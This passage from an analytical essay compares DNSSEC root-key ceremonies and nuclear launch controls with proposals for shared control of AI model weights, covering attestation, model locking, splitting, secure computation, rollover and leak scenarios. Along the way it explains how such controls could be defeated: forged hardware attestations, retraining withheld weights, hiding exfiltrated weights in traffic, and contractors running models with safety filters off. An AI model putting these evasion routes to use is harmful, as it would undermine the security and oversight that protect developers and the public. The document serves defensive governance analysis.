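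Several of these features come from the system's design rather than the nature of the DNS. The engineers made ceremonies rare by delegating daily work to a second key, and made requests checkable by turning a long fingerprint into a list of words. An AI use that lacks one of the six features might therefore gain it through a different design.

### Two tests outside AI

Two older systems can show whether the list includes the right features. The first is the certificate system that browsers use to check websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it receives a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to the bank's domain. Organisations called certificate authorities sign these statements, and browsers trust a stored list of the authorities' root keys. An authority usually keeps its root key offline and uses it to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which are online and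 sign customers' certificates automatically.

The other system controls nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a weapon to prevent anyone from using it without the correct code. The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or to carry out a critical step alone. Sastry and colleagues describe permissive action links as systems that require several authorised people. That description fits the two-person rule better, although armed forces combine the two. Together they have to keep a weapon locked against everyone without authority and allow it to be unlocked at once on a valid order.

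| Premise | Offline root key of a certificate authority | Online intermediate key | Permissive action link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare act | Yes | No, it signs continuously | Yes, but without notice |
| Small and checkable | Yes, a key with a name and dates | Only by software | The origin of the order, but not its wisdom |
| Secret stays in, output safe to copy | Yes | Yes | No, the result is a usable weapon |
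| Replacement repairs a failure | Yes, through browser updates | Yes, by revoking the key | Only if a code leaks before use |
| Machines reject the rest | Partly, since browsers trust other authorities too | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, inside the weapon |
| No discretion, little to gain | Mostly | Less so, since authorities sell certificates | Little discretion, but much to gain |

The premises correctly distinguish certificate authorities' offline root keys from the intermediate keys that sign customers' certificates. Authorities hold key ceremonies for the root keys, but nobody could assemble a quorum for every customer's certificate. The security of the intermediate keys depends instead on automated checks and on the security of the servers that submit signing requests. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates,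 including one for Google's domains, without extracting a signing key. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

The speed of a repair depends on the machines that do the checking. In the separate certificate system that secures internet routing, the standard procedure for replacing an authority's key is to keep the old and new keys side by side for at least 24 hours before the new one takes over, according to BTW Media. Networks that rely on the certificates may refresh their copies only once a day, so a faster change could cause some of them to misidentify which routes are authorised.

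The premise about machines has an unstated condition, which is that they must reject approvals from anyone outside the quorum as well as requests with no approval. Certificate authorities also show why this condition is needed. Browsers trust many authorities, and most can vouch for almost any domain, so a perfect ceremony at one authority gives no protection against carelessness at another.

The premise about rarity needs a further condition, that the action can also wait. A root ceremony can, as it did when a safe jammed in February 2020, but an order to launch nuclear weapons may have to take effect within minutes. If each of seven holders had only an even chance of being reachable that quickly, a 3-of-7 quorum would fail to form about 23% of the time, compared with 0.02% if each had a 90% chance. Armed forces deal with this by keeping crews on duty around the clock, which would be hard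 to ask of volunteers.

The United States has relied on permissive action links since the 1960s, although they do not meet the premises about safe output and repair. Shared control can therefore be useful without meeting all six premises. The premises explain how the root key can be safe with part-time volunteers, published scripts and deposit boxes that ICANN could drill open. Nuclear forces rely instead on armed guards, vetted staff, secrecy and military discipline where a mistake cannot be undone.

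These substitutes make the holders less independent. Two launch officers serve under the same command, and their job is to check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is justified. In the United States, only the president has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, so the two-person rule protects against a rogue officer but not against a bad presidential order. BTW Media makes a similar point about registries, where three people who report through one chain of command may meet a required headcount without being independent. Launch controls divide only the execution of a decision, whereas a veto over AI training would give several governments a share in the decision itself. Launch controls are therefore a weaker precedent for such a veto than the comparison suggests.

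## Model weights under shared control

The simplest proposal is to encrypt a model's weights and split the decryption key among several holders. A developer could use Shamir's method to divide a 256-bit key into seven shares, any three of which are enough to rebuild it.

Splitting the encryption key among several holders protects a stored model well. A company that keeps a retired model may need the key only once in several years, and the holders could meet in a room, much as the root key's crypto officers do. The main risk is that losing five shares would make the model unrecoverable.

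A model is harder to protect while it is running. To answer a user, an ordinary processor must multiply the decrypted weights by numbers that represent the user's text. Once three holders have supplied their shares, the decrypted weights are in the server's memory, where anyone with administrative control of the server can copy them. Threshold decryption would keep the key itself secret for the next use, but it would still put the decrypted weights in memory. Holders who refuse later requests cannot stop a server that is already running.

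The root key avoids this problem because it is only a kilobyte or two and the module can do all the signing itself. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and producing a single token (a word or part of a word) can involve many billions of those weights. No hardware security module has the memory or speed for that, so the weights have to be used outside one.

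### Why people cannot approve every request

Suppose a company runs a model on 10,000 servers, each of which restarts once a week because of updates, faults or changes in demand. A restart clears the memory, so the server needs the key again. This produces about 1,430 requests a day, or roughly one a minute. If three holders each spent two minutes on every request, they would work a combined 143 hours a day. Slow responses would also leave servers idle. If each of seven holders had a 50% chance of answering promptly, a 3-of-7 quorum would fail to form in time for about 320 of the day's requests.

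Nearly every request would come from a server just like the previous one, so the holders would have little to examine, and after a few hundred requests most would approve by reflex. The company could reduce the number of requests by letting servers store the key between restarts or by keeping a decrypted copy nearby, but either would give some machine permanent access without a quorum.

### A signed policy and an automatic key service

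The root key's operators avoid daily ceremonies by delegating routine signing to Verisign, and a similar arrangement could work for model weights. A quorum would meet occasionally to sign a policy naming the approved software and hardware, and an automatic service would release the decryption key to any machine that matched the policy. If machines restarted 10,000 times a week, a 13-week policy would cover about 130,000 key releases.

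The key service needs a way to check what software a remote server is running. Many server processors now include a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. They can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software it is running. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Weights*, a guide from the machine identity website NHIMG, describes how to combine the two. The key service checks the attestation, including a fingerprint of the inference code, before it releases the key, and the server decrypts the weights only inside the protected area.

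With a quorum added, the sequence could run as follows:

1. The developer writes the inference software. Outside reviewers read the source code and build the program themselves, to confirm that they get the same fingerprint as the developer.
2. Three of seven holders sign a policy that lists this fingerprint, the permitted processors and firmware versions, and an expiry date.
3. The key service, which runs in protected hardware of its own, checks the three signatures and loads the policy.
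4. A server starts. Its processor records a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads, and the server creates a temporary pair of keys inside the protected area.
5. The key service sends the server a random number. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprints, the random number and the temporary public key, using a signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
6. The key service checks this signature and compares the report with the policy. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it.
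7. The server recovers the decryption key inside the protected area and decrypts the weights there. Before it passes them to its accelerators, the specialised processors that do most of the work, it checks their attestations too.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old but valid report from a server. The temporary key pair prevents an operator from waiting for an uncompromised server to pass the check and then intercepting and reading the reply, because only the protected area has the private key needed to read it.

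| | Root zone | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional act of the quorum | Signing the key sets for a quarter | Signing a release policy |
| What the quorum approves | Verisign's zone-signing key | Software fingerprints and a list of hardware |
| Who does the daily work | Verisign | An automatic key service |
| What happens if the quorum stops | Resolvers reject answers once the signatures expire | Servers that restart after the policy expires cannot get the key |

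The last row shows where the AI scheme is weaker than DNSSEC. An expired signature affects every validating resolver, whereas an expired policy affects a server only when it next needs the key. The approved software could erase the weights on the expiry date, but the holders would then depend on that software to enforce their decision.

Software also changes more often than Verisign's key. If the developer updated its inference program every week, the holders would meet 13 times a quarter instead of once, each time to approve a new fingerprint for a large body of code. The developer could partly solve this by keeping the program that handles the weights small and putting everything that changes often outside the protected area. The small program would load the weights, accept text and return text, with no function for exporting anything else. Reviewers could then study it closely, and the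 holders would seldom need to approve a new version.

The holders could confirm only that the fingerprint matched the program the reviewers had read. An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program contained a flaw that let an attacker read its memory, every server running it would still pass the check.

### What the holders must trust instead

Under this design, a corrupt system administrator can no longer simply copy the memory. An attacker would instead try to obtain a false attestation. Anyone with the chip manufacturer's signing keys could certify an ordinary computer as a protected one, and the key service would send it the decryption key. The design therefore relies on one company to vouch for every machine the policy admits, even if three of seven holders signed that policy.

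The key service also concentrates risk. A developer could reduce this risk by having five organisations each run a service that holds one share of the key. Three of them would have to accept a server's attestation independently before the server could decrypt anything. Independent holders would again take part in every key release, but automatically, and production could continue if one organisation failed. This arrangement would not protect against a forged attestation, because all five services would check it against the same manufacturer's certificates and accept it.

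Trusted execution environments also have a poor record against determined attackers. Ansari lists a series of attacks on Intel's SGX, an earlier type of protected area, and takes them as a warning that such protection is hard to make robust. Some attacks work out secrets from how long a computation takes or how much power it uses. Ansari also notes that manufacturers build some cryptographic methods into the hardware, so if a method becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the chip.

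Physical access makes an attack much easier. The 2025 academic paper *TEE.fail* showed that inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory could be used to extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with these keys could produce attestations for a protected area that did not exist. Intel and AMD do not claim to stop this kind of physical attack. Their products aim mainly to protect a customer from a cloud company's software and remote administrators, and cloud companies risk their reputation if their staff tamper with machines. A quorum over weights, however, may have to restrain the organisation that owns the building where the servers are kept.

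Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested that countries could use protected areas to evaluate each other's models. Only code that both sides had approved would run, and neither would see the other's sensitive data. They cautioned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. For monitoring deployed models, they thought it promising to use strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and to watch that data centre closely. Guards and cameras would then protect against the physical attacks that the chips cannot withstand, as they do for the root key's modules.

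A large model also has to run on many accelerators at once, so the links between them need protection too. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend confidential computing across a rack of 72 accelerators, including the links between them. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on graphics processors did not yet support work across several of them, but that statement came from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues and was already out of date. A rack of 72 accelerators has ample memory for a terabyte of weights, so protected inference on a very large model is becoming practical. A training run across thousands of accelerators also needs protected links between racks. Nvidia did not say in its announcement how well the rack would withstand an attacker who could open it.

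Some companies already run models this way. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) reports that Google's Private AI Compute places models such as Gemini inside protected areas on Google's own accelerators. Google built the service to keep users' data private. It therefore shows that protected inference can work in a commercial product, but not that outsiders can restrict how a developer uses its own weights.

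### Two employees and two organisations

Developers have so far concentrated on a simpler control, requiring a colleague's approval before anyone accesses the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommended it for all frontier developers in 2023. Its *Frontier Model Security* describes a system in which nobody has permanent access to critical infrastructure and employees must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason.

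Anthropic reported in May 2025 how it had applied shared control of model weights under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, provide a justification and obtain a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account should therefore be unable to reach the weights, and the security team has fewer accesses to monitor.

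Two-party authorisation was one of a package of more than 100 controls. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* presents it as a standard practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations, and describes limits on outgoing data as more particular to AI. Model weights are so large that a slow connection can help prevent their theft. Sending a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which gives the security team time to notice. Such limits would not protect the root key in the same way, because it is only a kilobyte or two and can be sent almost instantly.

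Two-party authorisation resembles a 2-of-*n* quorum, but how closely depends on how the company picks the second person. Suppose each employee has a 5% chance of being corrupt or careless enough to approve anything. If the system assigns an approver at random, a dishonest employee has a 5% chance of getting a bad request through. If the employee can choose among 20 eligible coworkers, the chance that at least one of them would approve rises to 64%. Logging requests and reviewing them afterwards makes cheating riskier, but the employee may have stolen the weights before the review.

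Anthropic's standard covers only insiders its policy calls "basic", who have no access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access. Two-party control may still hinder an employee who can request access, but Anthropic does not promise that its defences as a whole will stop that person. According to the policy's version history, Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated the standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

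Most of this discussion uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, with budgets of up to about $1 million. Level 4 should stop routine operations by leading states, with budgets of up to about $10 million. Level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to about $1 billion.

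*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay on the security of companies' internal models, places frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3. That rating may be too high for Anthropic's standard on insider threats, because RAND's level 3 covers insiders, while Anthropic's standard excludes those with the best opportunity to steal model weights.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set out its own levels of increasingly strict control over weights. The higher levels would stop any individual from accessing the weights alone and eventually confine the weights to hardware with confidential computing. A February 2025 revision replaced these levels with a recommended RAND security level for each dangerous capability, including level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Neither version gives anyone outside Google a share in the decision.

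The main difference from the root key is that both approvers work for the same company. They can protect the company against a dishonest colleague, a stolen laptop or a careless mistake, but they cannot protect the public from the company itself, which can instruct both of them, change the rules or rewrite the software that enforces the approval. A government with power over the company can do the same. The root key's crypto officers do not work for ICANN, and ICANN could hardly override them without leaving evidence.

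Shared control of model weights is harder when another company hosts the model. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic promises to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The post has a point about physical control, since a cloud company's staff can reach the machines that run a customer's model. Anthropic's report requires outside hosts to have equivalent protections, including safeguards against insiders and approval for access to deployed models, but a host's employees would enforce those rules on one another. Releasing the key only to attested machines would give the developer some independent protection against the host, within the limits of the hardware.

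Anthropic's plans for 2026 and 2027 go beyond two-party approval, although they remain inside the company. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, without focusing on matching physical security. It had also explored what it would have to change to operate on networks cut off from the outside. In May it had doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. It aims to complete most of a wider list of security improvements by July 2027.

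The company also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and it now signs all its internal token traffic. The signing has already detected one rare and harmless fault. These measures are closer to what the root key does, because they would reveal that somebody had replaced or altered the model, but they would not keep the weights secret.

Anthropic's roadmap also provides for independent evaluators embedded in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information, but it does not give them shares of a key or a veto over access to the weights.

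Better protection for the weights would not determine who may use the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a credential for its models. They used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights, and even a perfect quorum over the decryption key would not have stopped the contractors, because they sent their requests to servers that already had the key.

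### Locking weights during training

When a developer encrypts a finished model, it has already had the unencrypted weights on its own machines. The key holders have to trust that it deleted every other copy, because nobody can prove a deletion. A quorum meant to restrain the developer would have to control the weights before the developer had them.

Under model locking, researchers could train and test a model on locked hardware, but the saved files would be useless elsewhere until an oversight body released the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes putting a secure processor between each accelerator and the rest of the system. The processor would encrypt any piece of the model that left the chip. The oversight body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. For a world of rival powers, the paper suggests joint decryption,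 in which several parties must authorise a release together.

With joint decryption, the regulators of five countries might each hold one share, and any three could release a model. They would do this once per model or major version, which is rare enough for them to meet in person. Losing the key would matter less than it would for an ordinary encrypted file, because the developer could still use the model where it was trained. In these respects, locking the weights fits the root key's pattern better than requiring a quorum for every server.

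The DNSSEC model is a worse fit for the decision the holders have to make. A crypto officer compares a list of words, whereas these regulators would have to judge whether a model was safe to release. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the code and weights in an evaluation match those in deployment or training, so the regulators could at least make sure they unlocked only the weights that the evaluators had tested. But as Scher and Thiergart also note, the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so the regulators could follow a sound procedure and still approve a dangerous model.

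Training needs exceptions to the lock. In a run on thousands of chips, some will fail, so the developer regularly saves the model and can resume from the last save. Replacement chips must be able to decrypt those saved files without a meeting of five regulators, so the key has to be available automatically inside the training cluster. The regulators can then control only what leaves the cluster, so locking cannot stop a developer from misusing its own model. For this reason, the proposal would combine locking with limits on training.

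The proposal, citing Scher and Thiergart, estimates that the mechanism needs another one to five years of research. It describes the mechanism as difficult to implement because manufacturers would have to adapt their chips. Governments would also have to require the locked chips for large training runs, since developers would otherwise have little reason to buy them. Inspectors could check compliance by visiting training facilities and watching for unapproved public releases of models. A secret transfer to another data centre would be much harder to spot.

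### Holding back part of the model

Another way to lock a model is to remove some of its weights. AdaLoc, a method from Wang and colleagues, sets a small number of influential weights to zero in the distributed model. The key is a list of those weights' positions and original values, and anyone who has it can restore the model in one step. The owner can also update the model by changing only the weights in the key, so users do not have to download the rest again.

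Tests of AdaLoc covered six networks for recognising images or processing text, including ResNet-152 and BERT. With the key, the updated models matched or exceeded the accuracy of fully retrained models. Without it, accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing, for example to 1.02% on a test with 100 image categories. With earlier methods, updated models were still up to 87% accurate without a key.

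These networks are far smaller than current commercial language models, so it is uncertain whether such a small key would disable a commercial model. Wang and colleagues also assume that trusted hardware stores the key and releases it. Once that hardware restores the missing weights, the complete model is in memory, the same problem that arises when an encrypted file is decrypted.

To avoid this, the parties could keep their parts of the model separate even while it runs. One company might hold the first half of a network's layers and another the second half. The first would process the user's text and send its intermediate results to the second, which would finish the calculation. This method, called model splitting, adds little computation because each party does its share of the ordinary work on unencrypted numbers.

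If the weights are split among several parties without spare copies, any party can stop the model by switching off its part, so the split is an *n*-of-*n* rule. If five parties each kept their servers running 99% of the time and failed independently, the whole model would be available about 95% of the time, with about 18 days of downtime a year. Giving each part to two parties would reduce downtime, but a smaller group could then assemble the whole model.

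The missing part may also be replaceable. Someone who holds four fifths of a trained network can fill the gap with random numbers and train only that portion until the network works again. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) studied how much training this would take. The experiments gave the attacker part of a trained network and all the training data or, for systems that learn by trial and error, a simulator. They covered image recognition with ImageNet, Atari games and tasks in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game environment.

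The number of missing weights mattered less than their type and location, so dividing a model equally by size may give the parties very unequal power. The networks that had learned by trial and error were harder to complete than the image networks, because the attacker had no record of the moves the trained system would have made. Martic and colleagues concluded that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive.

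The security of splitting therefore depends on how much it would cost an attacker to restore the missing part. If this took 5% of the original training and the original cost $200 million, the attacker would need about $10 million. That is a large sum for a criminal group but no more than the budget RAND assigns to a routine state operation. The 2018 experiments used small networks and no language models. An attacker now could also start from published weights that somebody else had trained, but a developer may keep its training data secret, which would make the attacker's task harder than in these tests. Shamir's scheme is much more secure, because an attacker with too few shares cannot break it with any budget.

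### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Secure multiparty computation offers a stronger guarantee. Each party holds a share of every weight, and the parties calculate with the shares without reassembling the weights. Suppose a weight is 7 and two parties, working modulo 11, hold the random-looking shares 4 and 3, which add up to 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the first party computes 4 × 3 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, and the second computes 3 × 3 = 9. Their results add up to 10, which matches the direct calculation of 7 × 3 = 21 modulo 11, and neither party has learned the weight.

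Multiplying by a known number is easy, but if the input is also secret, the parties have to exchange messages for each multiplication. A language model performs billions of multiplications per token. Steps other than addition and multiplication, such as finding the largest of several numbers, take several rounds of messages. These messages account for most of the time and cost.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *PUMA* that their protocol let three parties run LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, at about five minutes per token. An ordinary graphics processor produces dozens of tokens a second from a model of that size, so the protocol was on the order of 10,000 times slower. A 500-token answer would have taken more than 40 hours. The weights remained secret as long as all three parties followed the protocol and no two colluded.

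With homomorphic encryption, one computer performs the whole calculation on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer that only the holders of the decryption key can read. To share control, a developer could encrypt the weights and split the decryption key among seven holders, so that three of them would have to help decrypt every answer. If fewer than three agreed, any new answers would immediately be unreadable, even if the encrypted model kept running.

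Secure inference has become more efficient but is still slow. In *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues processed one input to a BERT model in 37.3 seconds using graphics processors, while exchanging 164 megabytes of data. Ordinary inference on the same model takes a small fraction of a second. LLaMA-7B is tens of times larger than BERT, and a model with a trillion weights is thousands of times larger.

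Even that figure is too optimistic for shared control of weights. Most work on private inference aims to hide a customer's question from the company that runs the model. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, the company holds its weights unencrypted and only the customer's input is encrypted. Encrypting the weights too would slow the calculation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* accordingly still lists shared governance of models as an unsolved problem.

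If these methods became efficient enough to use, the holders would need servers that were always on, because they would have to take part in every answer. Seven volunteers with smart cards could not do this, and each holder's security would depend on an online computer, as Verisign's daily signing does. Where the protocol hides the user's question and the model's answer from the holders, they would also be unable to judge what they were helping to produce, and their servers would help produce instructions for a weapon just as they would any other answer.

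## Replacing a key and recalling a copy

If someone steals the root key, ICANN can replace it. ICANN carried out the key's second planned replacement, called a rollover, in October 2026. A model that serves customers has to be decrypted in some machine's memory, so its custodians must plan for a copy leaking.

### How a rollover works

PTI generated the new root key, KSK-2024, on 26 April 2024 and installed it at its other site that July, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. Getting the key to the world's resolvers was harder because ICANN does not run them.

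From 11 January 2025, the root zone's key set listed the new public key beside the old one, KSK-2017, which continued to sign the set. Most resolvers add a new root key automatically, using the RFC 5011 procedure. According to Wessels and Arends, a resolver that finds an unfamiliar root key in a validly signed set records it as a candidate, then adds it to its trust anchors if the key stays in the set for at least 30 days. The wait makes theft of the old key less dangerous. A thief could sign a set containing their own key, but the resolver would restart its 30-day count if it received a single genuine set without that key. Administrators can also install a trust anchor by hand or receive it with an operating system update.

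Signing moved to KSK-2024 on 11 October 2026. KSK-2017 stays in the key set without signing it until 11 January 2027, when PTI is due to mark it as revoked. To revoke it, PTI changes one bit in the key's published record and signs the set with both the old and new keys. Resolvers that follow the procedure then permanently stop trusting KSK-2017. Because the old key has to sign its own revocation, PTI must keep it safe and working until it has done so. IANA has scheduled the deletion of KSK-2017 for 29 April 2027, three years after PTI generated KSK-2024.

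### The changeover in October 2026

Most internet users noticed nothing. ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN had also received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing whether the rollover was the cause.

The problems users reported publicly involved equipment that lacked the new key. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, cites an administrator whose Zimbra mail servers could no longer look up signed domains if they ran Ubuntu 22.04 or older with validation switched on, and emails went undelivered. Operators had reported nothing on the main technical mailing list by the Tuesday after the change, but resolvers may store the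 old key set for up to two days, so some failures could appear late.

Niiranen (2026), a router owner, documented another failure in *ASUS missed the key*. The latest official firmware for the one-year-old ASUS router contained only the old trust anchor, although ASUS had released it on 31 August 2026. The day after the change, Reddit's main address still worked through the router, but its image addresses did not. Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers found all of them. Skipping validation made the failed lookups work again. An annoyed owner might well choose that fix, which would remove DNSSEC's protection.

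Such devices are hard to count. Some resolvers report to the root servers which root keys they trust, and Wessels and Arends (2026) found that more than 95% of them had the new key about 500 days after its publication. This figure excludes resolvers that send no reports. After the 2018 rollover, ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages that might have been connected to it. APNIC Labs (2018) thought the apparent lack of disruption should be checked against other data, because resolver reports give little direct information about how many users are affected.

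### Years of delay

The rollover also came much later than planned. KSK-2017 signed the root zone for eight years, but APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the intended working life of a root key as nominally five years, and Wessels and Arends mention an original plan to replace it every three years.

ICANN had scheduled the first rollover for October 2017. That May, Verisign began examining reports from resolvers at two of its root servers, as CircleID (2017) recounts. The reporting feature was new, and the data were confusing. Some resolvers reported keys that the root zone had never used. Others seemed to have the new key at one time and only the old key at another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address. ICANN postponed the change for a year. During the delay, the operators contacted software developers who had left the new key out of their code and resolver operators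 who did not seem to be using it.

The next rollover depended on hardware suppliers. The pandemic had already disrupted the schedule when PTI generated a replacement key, KSK-2023, in April 2023 and installed it at the second site in July. But the manufacturer of PTI's modules was leaving the business, and support for them would have ended while the key was still in use. Although nothing was wrong with the key itself, PTI abandoned it, switched to another vendor's modules and generated KSK-2024 the following year.

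### Replacing the key in an emergency

If the root key were stolen or lost, PTI would try to replace it in weeks, a process that normally takes years. IANA's emergency plan calls for an interim trust anchor within 48 hours and a key ceremony within 90 days. Resolver operators must get at least 30 days' notice before they have to rely on the new key. If PTI cannot arrange a ceremony quickly enough, it may generate the interim key without one, by "the best available means".

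Recovery is easier if PTI still has the old key. If a thief copies the key but PTI still has it, PTI must revoke it and may be able to introduce the new one automatically. If PTI has lost the key altogether, it cannot sign a revocation, and resolvers cannot learn the new key automatically. Their operators have to install it by hand, and a validating resolver without the new key will stop working.

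A spare key that resolvers already trust makes an emergency much easier to handle. When IANA announced KSK-2024, it said that publishing the key long in advance would also allow an earlier switch if necessary. Most resolvers therefore had a spare from February 2025 until the rollover. Once PTI revokes KSK-2017, they will have no spare until they have had time to learn the next root key, which IANA plans to generate on 30 April 2027.

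### Why revocation does not reach a copied model

Revoking a stolen root key doesn't require finding it. A thief could keep using KSK-2017 to make mathematically valid signatures, but a resolver that no longer trusted the key would reject them. Revocation changes which keys resolvers accept, so it has no effect on resolvers that miss the change. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had KSK-2010 among their trusted keys in 2026, seven years after its revocation. A thief with a copy of that key could still make signatures that those resolvers would accept.

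A thief can run a copied model on their own computer, and its output is just as useful whether or not the developer or anyone else approves.

The developer can still repair some thefts. If the thief took one share of a decryption key, the holders can refresh their shares without changing the key. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, which used arithmetic modulo 11, the secret was 7 and the shares were 10, 2 and 5. To refresh them, the holders jointly pick a random line through zero, say 4*x*, and add its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 to the old shares. Those heights are 4, 8 and 1 modulo 11, so the new shares are 3, 10 and 6, and any two of them still give 7. A thief who combined the first holder's old share with the second holder's new one would have two 10s and calculate the wrong secret, 10. The same method can exclude a custodian who leaves, if the others delete their old shares.

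If the thief has the whole decryption key but not the encrypted file, the developer can re-encrypt the weights under a new key and delete the old file. This is the closest equivalent to a rollover. But if the thief has both the key and the file, or a decrypted copy, re-encryption protects only the developer's copy. Appointing new custodians or raising the threshold doesn't secure the stolen one either.

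Complete loss of the root key is harder to repair than theft, whereas theft of an AI model's weights is harder to repair than loss, provided that the developer has a backup.

### What a slow connection buys

Since a developer cannot recall a copy, it needs to stop the copying before it finishes. The time available is the size of the model divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16.8 trillion bits, or 2.1 terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, sending it takes 28 minutes.

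A thief with access to computers inside the data centre could shrink the model first. Developers often round weights to 4 bits to save memory, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality.

| Outbound speed | Full copy (16 bits per weight) | Reduced copy (4 bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 28 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
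| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 12 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 4.9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 194 days | 49 days |

These transfer times help only if somebody notices the theft and cuts the connection. If a security team takes three days to detect an intruder, an intruder copying at 100 megabits a second will have copied the whole model by then. At 10 megabits a second, the intruder will have about 15% of the full copy or 62% of the reduced one. Even a partial copy may be valuable, since someone with most of a trained network can sometimes retrain the rest.

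A company that sells only text could set a low limit on outbound traffic without inconveniencing its customers. A service producing a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends 32 megabits of text a second. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would need about 20 months to send the full copy and five months to send the reduced one. Images and video need much more bandwidth, so a service that generates them would need a higher limit.

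The developer itself also has to move the weights. At 100 megabits a second, sending each version of the model to a new data centre would take two days, so the developer will want a faster channel. Requiring a quorum to open that channel would work fairly well, because opening it is rare, can usually wait a few hours and involves a destination that the holders can check. These measures would not stop someone inside the building from copying the model to a pocket-sized drive.

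### Published, stolen, imitated and licensed models

After a copy gets out, the developer may still control who can access the developer's servers, get future updates and, if the hardware supports it, use the chips. How much this control helps depends on the kind of copy.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can later remove the download page and stop releasing updates, but people who already have the files can keep running and sharing them. The same can happen after a restricted release. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but that did not affect the ones people had already downloaded. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes, which would have taken less than three hours to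 send at 100 megabits a second.

Unpublished commercial models have leaked too. In October 2022, an intruder broke into the systems of NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, and its image models soon circulated online. Hobbyists merged them with other models, so deleting every exact copy would still have left the merged versions. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its language models. In both the Meta and Mistral leaks, the developer had deliberately given the files to someone outside the company, and a quorum guarding the original would probably have approved those transfers.

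The developer of a stolen model can close the thief's accounts on its own service and withhold new versions. The copy will lose commercial value as better models appear, but it will remain just as capable of dangerous tasks. It will also lack later safety fixes, which the thief would have little reason to install.

Cloud companies could try to act as resolvers by refusing to run files on a list of stolen models. An exact fingerprint would be easy to evade, because changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint without noticeably changing how the model behaves. A test for similar weights would be harder to fool, but thieves could avoid it by using their own machines. At 4 bits per weight, the model in the table takes up 525 gigabytes, which fits in one server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators, a size data centres have used for years.

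Someone can imitate a model without its weights. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University collected 52,000 examples of instructions and answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train the smallest LLaMA model. The resulting model, Alpaca, behaved in many ways like the OpenAI model. The examples came to tens of megabytes, which would take a few seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. An outbound limit that blocked them would also block ordinary customers.

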